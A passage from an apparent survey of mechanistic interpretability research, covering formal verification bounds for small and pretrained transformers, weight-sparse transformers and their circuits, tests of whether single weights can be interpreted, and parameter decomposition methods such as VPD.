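Each neuron has its own phase and contributes one thin slice of the integral. With enough neurons at evenly spread phases, the sum is close to the right-hand side, so the layer's role has a short description even though no neuron performs it alone. Checking how closely the neurons' phases and weights match the integral gives an upper bound on the error, without running every neuron on every pair of numbers.

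Modular addition is one example of a group operation. Another is combining two rearrangements of a set of objects into a third. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to test explanations of networks trained on such operations:

1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a minimum for the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
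3. Calculate a maximum for how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones.

If no logit differs by more than 1, for example, a margin above 2 guarantees that the real network is right.

According to an earlier explanation, a neuron's response is constant on certain subsets of the group, called cosets. In addition modulo 6, for example, the even numbers and the odd numbers are cosets. If this explanation were complete, a proof could check one member of each coset and skip the rest, but the explanation had shortcomings that prevented a compact proof. The paper's own explanation, which uses finer structure in the neurons' weights, gave informative bounds for a majority of the trained networks. These results favour the newer explanation, although it does not account for some networks that learned the same task.

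### Attempts on larger models

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) judged that formally verifying large, general AI systems was well beyond what interpretability could support, and noted that even the proofs for one-layer models had been very difficult to produce. Two studies from 2026 obtained formal bounds for parts of pretrained language models by covering far fewer inputs.

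In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from one prompt and let every number in its token embeddings vary by up to ε. They then calculate bounds on how far a head's attention can change. These bounds are much tighter when they take into account that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose that three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges alone would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But because the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, so the first must be the largest.

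They tested the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 in GPT-2 Small, which Wang and colleagues had identified, on 60 John-and-Mary prompts. Ordinary runs had suggested the same role for both heads. For ε = 0.0005, they could certify on every prompt that the token receiving the most attention from head 0.10 stays the same, but they could do this for head 0.1 on only 1.7% of prompts. At ε = 0.002, certification failed for head 0.10 too.

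These neighbourhoods are very small. By the paper's calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so each certificate covers infinitely many embedding vectors but only one sentence. It tests how stable a head's attention is, and gives no guarantee for another name or a reworded prompt.

Later layers are harder. Zhang and colleagues approximate the preceding layers by a linear function and must bound the error of that approximation. They have a formula for a guaranteed bound, but in practice they use a tighter estimate from samples, enlarged by a safety factor. A search of 450 combinations of samples and values of ε found no counterexample, which is good evidence but isn't a proof. In GPT-2 Medium, they certified 41.1% of cases, while an adversarial search found no failure in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

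Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how far transcoders and sparse autoencoders can depart from the models they are meant to explain. They used a verifier to compute an upper bound on the error at each layer of GPT-2 when words in a prompt are replaced by synonyms. The bounds grew in later layers. Direct searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so the growth was not due only to loose bounds.

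Training a sparse autoencoder with the verifier in mind reduced the certified error at layer 6 by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay among the top 20. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, whose most likely next token changed for 21% of prompts after a single synonym replacement.

Because the verifiers could not follow a set of prompts through the whole model, Ladner and Althoff ran the altered prompts, collected the vectors that reached each layer, and verified the region spanned by those vectors. The result covers every vector in that region, but another valid combination of synonyms could produce a vector outside it. Extending the guarantee to every valid combination would require bounding the effect of every earlier attention and MLP layer, where errors can add up as they did in the QK circuit of the four-number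 model.

It is also less clear what to prove about a larger model. The largest of four numbers has an exact definition, so a program can check any answer, but most text has no single correct next token. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that a guarantee for an AI agent would need a model of the environment in which the agent acts, which may be impossible to describe formally.

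## Models trained or decomposed so that single weights can be read

Turner and colleagues suspected that tokens and features were the wrong units for a table of virtual weights. In 2025 and 2026, researchers changed the units in two ways. Some trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero, leaving few connections to interpret. Others rewrote the weight matrices of ordinary models as sums of simpler parts.

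### Features of the activations and features of the model

Part of the motivation is an argument against looking for features in activations alone. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer's values, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. They argue that a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer is likely to find features of the activations.

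In the simplest example, a model computes a function of two numbers, x and y. Every point (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. The activations still trace the curve, because the model computes them from the inputs. A researcher could therefore find features for segments of the curve, even though the model doesn't use the curve.

In another example, a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder could learn one feature for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for every object. But its training rewards having few active features, so it will instead learn one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", with only one active for every object. Both sets of features describe the activations perfectly, so the later layers have to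 be examined to determine which set the model uses.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points to a similar problem in practice. If automated scores for sparse autoencoder features do not distinguish a trained model from a random one, a high score is weak evidence that the model learned to use the feature.

The best reply, which several commenters made, is that researchers can change a feature and check whether the output changes as expected. This test should expose the curve segments, since changing them would have no consistent effect. Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that changing a direction that merely overlaps with one the model uses will also have some effect. They add that anyone who uses the model's later computation to choose features has already stopped studying activations in isolation, as they recommend. They don't claim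 their argument is conclusive, but the exchange gives good reason to combine activations with other evidence. One of their suggestions was to decompose the weights directly.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

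A neuron in a weight-sparse model can read from and write to only a few dimensions, or channels, of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training tends to keep it in one place. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. But sparsity guarantees only that there are few connections, so each remaining one still needs to be tested for usefulness.

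Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it with everything else fixed at its average over the training text. At the same task loss, these circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

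The circuit for closing strings works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output in its keys, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

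The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without any task prompts. They are less hopeful about a circuit for closing lists, whose six main channels have 283 connections. Parts they left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

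Gao and colleagues did, however, use the list circuit to predict failures on inputs they had not tested. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 40 tokens has the same average as a flat list with 1 in 20, so no threshold can separate them. The researchers correctly predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it treat a flat list as nested. The failure on long lists also occurred in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability.

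Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models had a better trade-off between circuit size and capability, but it remains difficult to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

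To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. They changed the channel that encodes quotation mark type in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a different task had a weaker effect.

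### Small circuits that the full model does not use

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then compared the circuits with the full models and found several mismatches.

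- Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task. When the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, about 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The real version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
- In one circuit, a head attended equally to every token, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name.
- One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model.

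The clearest mismatch was in how the circuits generalised. In a simplified John-and-Mary task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned on prompts where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. This shortcut always fails when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, counting only the two pronouns. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0.

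Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and says that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. The results also depend partly on a change to the method. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of using averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

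The replication therefore shows that small size, readability and low task loss are not enough to establish that a circuit is right, though it doesn't show that the string circuit is wrong. The list circuit has better support because its prediction about long lists also held in the unpruned model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits describe what weights do on one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a simple explanation across the training distribution. They sampled nonzero weights from MLP layers and tested each one automatically:

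1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a body of text, and find the tokens where its predictions change most.
2. Show the surrounding text to a language model and ask for a short Python function that predicts where the weight matters. Collect 100 candidates.
3. For each function, run the model with the weight restored only where the function is true, then only where it is false.

With L for the loss, the share of the weight's effect that a function recovers is

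recovery = (L_removed − L_restored) / (L_removed − L_normal)

The inverse is the recovery measured when the weight is restored only where the function is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose the normal loss is 3.000 and removing the weight raises it to 3.010. If restoring the weight only where the function is true gives a loss of 3.001, and restoring it only where the function is false gives 3.009, then the recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens.

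The strictest version scored the chosen function on ten new samples of text and required the average to pass reliably:

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

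Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Most nonzero weights fail even in the sparse models, although about a quarter of those with large effects pass.

Some of the failures may come from the test itself, because the functions use mainly nearby tokens and cannot easily express a condition such as being inside a string. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change how the four models ranked.

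The explanations can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate functions for these weights pick out one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other categories.

The test by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim concerns individual weights, but its evidence is activation-based because every score comes from ablation on text. It shows when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. The new samples came from the same kind of text as the first, so the test does not establish whether the explanations would hold for other kinds of text.

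### Splitting weight matrices into components

Parameter decomposition looks for better units in an already trained model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

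This first method was costly and sensitive to its settings, according to Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their replacement splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents that each read one direction, v_c, and write another, u_c. In the version of the method that researchers now use, a remainder Δ makes the sum exact:

W = Δ + sum over c of u_c v_c^T

The singular value decomposition of an attention head has the same form, but its directions must be at right angles, so it can't have more terms than the matrix has dimensions. Parameter decomposition has neither restriction, and it requires running the model because it chooses terms by their effect on the model's output.

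A second neural network predicts each subcomponent's importance at each token, g_c, on a scale from 0 (can be removed) to 1 (must be kept). During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g_c and 1 and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions. Another penalty pushes the importances down.

The random multipliers keep the method from discarding subcomponents whose effects cancel, an error that may explain some of Drori's results. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a search for the smallest circuit could discard both. But multiplying the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.9 lowers the logit by 3.5. The method is penalized for this change unless it marks both as important. A commenter on Drori's post, who works on parameter decomposition, suggested testing circuits in a similar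 way, by removing random or deliberately harmful subsets of the discarded nodes.

Randomly sampled multipliers are rarely the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the multipliers that change the output most. VPD adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important on many tokens, because one subcomponent could otherwise combine two unrelated functions.

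### What VPD recovered from a small language model

The researchers at Goodfire and their collaborators applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token.

The loss shows how well these subcomponents reproduce the model without the remainder Δ:

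| Subcomponents used | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Unimportant ones multiplied at random | 2.84 |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Together, the subcomponents nearly match the original model, but the ones marked as important perform substantially worse on their own. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

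VPD also falls well short of its aim that unimportant subcomponents should be removable in any combination. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after a 20-step search for harmful multipliers and 25 after a 160-step search, by which point the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. An unrestricted search can exploit noise, much as small leftovers could combine in the worst case in the proofs for the four-number model. There is no agreed threshold for when such a failure counts against the decomposition rather than as noise.

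More encouragingly, the number of VPD subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. VPD also reconstructed the model better than transcoders for a given number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods with matching objectives.

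The clearest example of a role is in layer 1, where several heads attend to recent tokens. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each spread across heads, account for much of this behaviour. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query subcomponent had little effect. A separate table for each head would have split this role among them.

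The researchers could compute the strength of such a pair from weights, but not whether it raises or lowers attention. The pair contributes

(v_q · x_i)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

to the score, leaving out the rotation that encodes distance. The middle factor is fixed, but the outer two can be positive or negative depending on the input. The researchers therefore took their usual signs from runs of the model.

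VPD may have difficulty separating several circuits in one layer when all of them are in use on every token, a limitation acknowledged in the discussion under the post announcing the paper.

### Decomposing part of a model

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, and researchers often care about only one behaviour. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a version that decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs. It leaves the rest of each matrix as one undivided remainder, and uses ordinary text to check that the subcomponents interfere as little as possible with other behaviour.

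When they targeted CSS, the language for styling web pages, they found 1,638 subcomponents in the same four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model built from only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (KL divergence of about 0.6) but failed on other languages, where the divergence was at least 2.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied how a 12-layer model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to these prompts erased the completions and hardly affected other text. They then swapped the output directions in two pairs of subcomponents, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", including inside ordinary code. The successful swap is stronger evidence than accurate reconstruction, because the training had not optimised for it. However, the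 task is easy, since each completion is a short memorised sequence.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026) make more use of activations in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They argue that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that its weights alone don't show which decomposition matches the mechanisms the model uses. Their method learns sparse features of the residual stream and uses each feature to switch one weight component on or off. The active components must reproduce the matrix's output, so the method doesn't need the model's final predictions as a training signal.

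This made it practical to decompose a single matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model picked the odd one out among examples 62% of the time with the new components and 20% of the time with VPD's, the same rate as guessing. In GPT-2 Small, the method recovered components that match known roles in the John-and-Mary circuit, such as head 3.0's detection of a repeated name.

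To reach this scale, Cao and colleagues weakened the requirements on the decomposition. They dropped the penalties that make the components sum to the original weights and make the decomposition hold up when components are removed in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection applies at least partly here too, because the features must reconstruct the residual stream and so can still reflect patterns in the text that later layers do not use.

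### Inputs unlike the fitted data

In VPD, the equation for W is true for every input because it only rewrites the same matrix. The dot products between subcomponents are also fixed. But the choice of decomposition and the predicted importances both come from running the model on text, so a VPD subcomponent combines weight-based and activation-based evidence. Its name also depends on data, since researchers name it by looking at the text on which it is important.

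The data can leave the way a matrix is split into parts undetermined. Suppose a matrix takes two numbers, x_1 and x_2, and outputs x_1, so its weights are (1, 0). We can split these into (1, 7) and (0, −7). If x_2 is 0 throughout the data, the first part produces the whole output and the second appears unimportant. If x_2 is 1 on a new input, the parts contribute x_1 + 7 and −7. Their sum is still x_1, but removing the second part now changes the output by 7.

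Vigouroux and Sharkey found this problem when they decomposed the 12-layer model using only the two import prompts. The subcomponents reproduced the right completions, but removing them had large side effects on other text. Adding ordinary text to the training largely solved the problem for that kind of text, but could not solve it for directions that the model rarely uses on ordinary text.

Even with broad data, the decomposition depends partly on the random seed. When researchers decomposed the whole four-layer model twice with different seeds and matched the most similar subcomponents, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.5 for both their read and write directions. Some of the difference may be harmless, since the same computation can have more than one valid description. The importances are also fitted only to the training text, so to know whether a subcomponent stays unimportant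 on unfamiliar input, a researcher has to run the model on that input or prove a limit on the subcomponent's effect.
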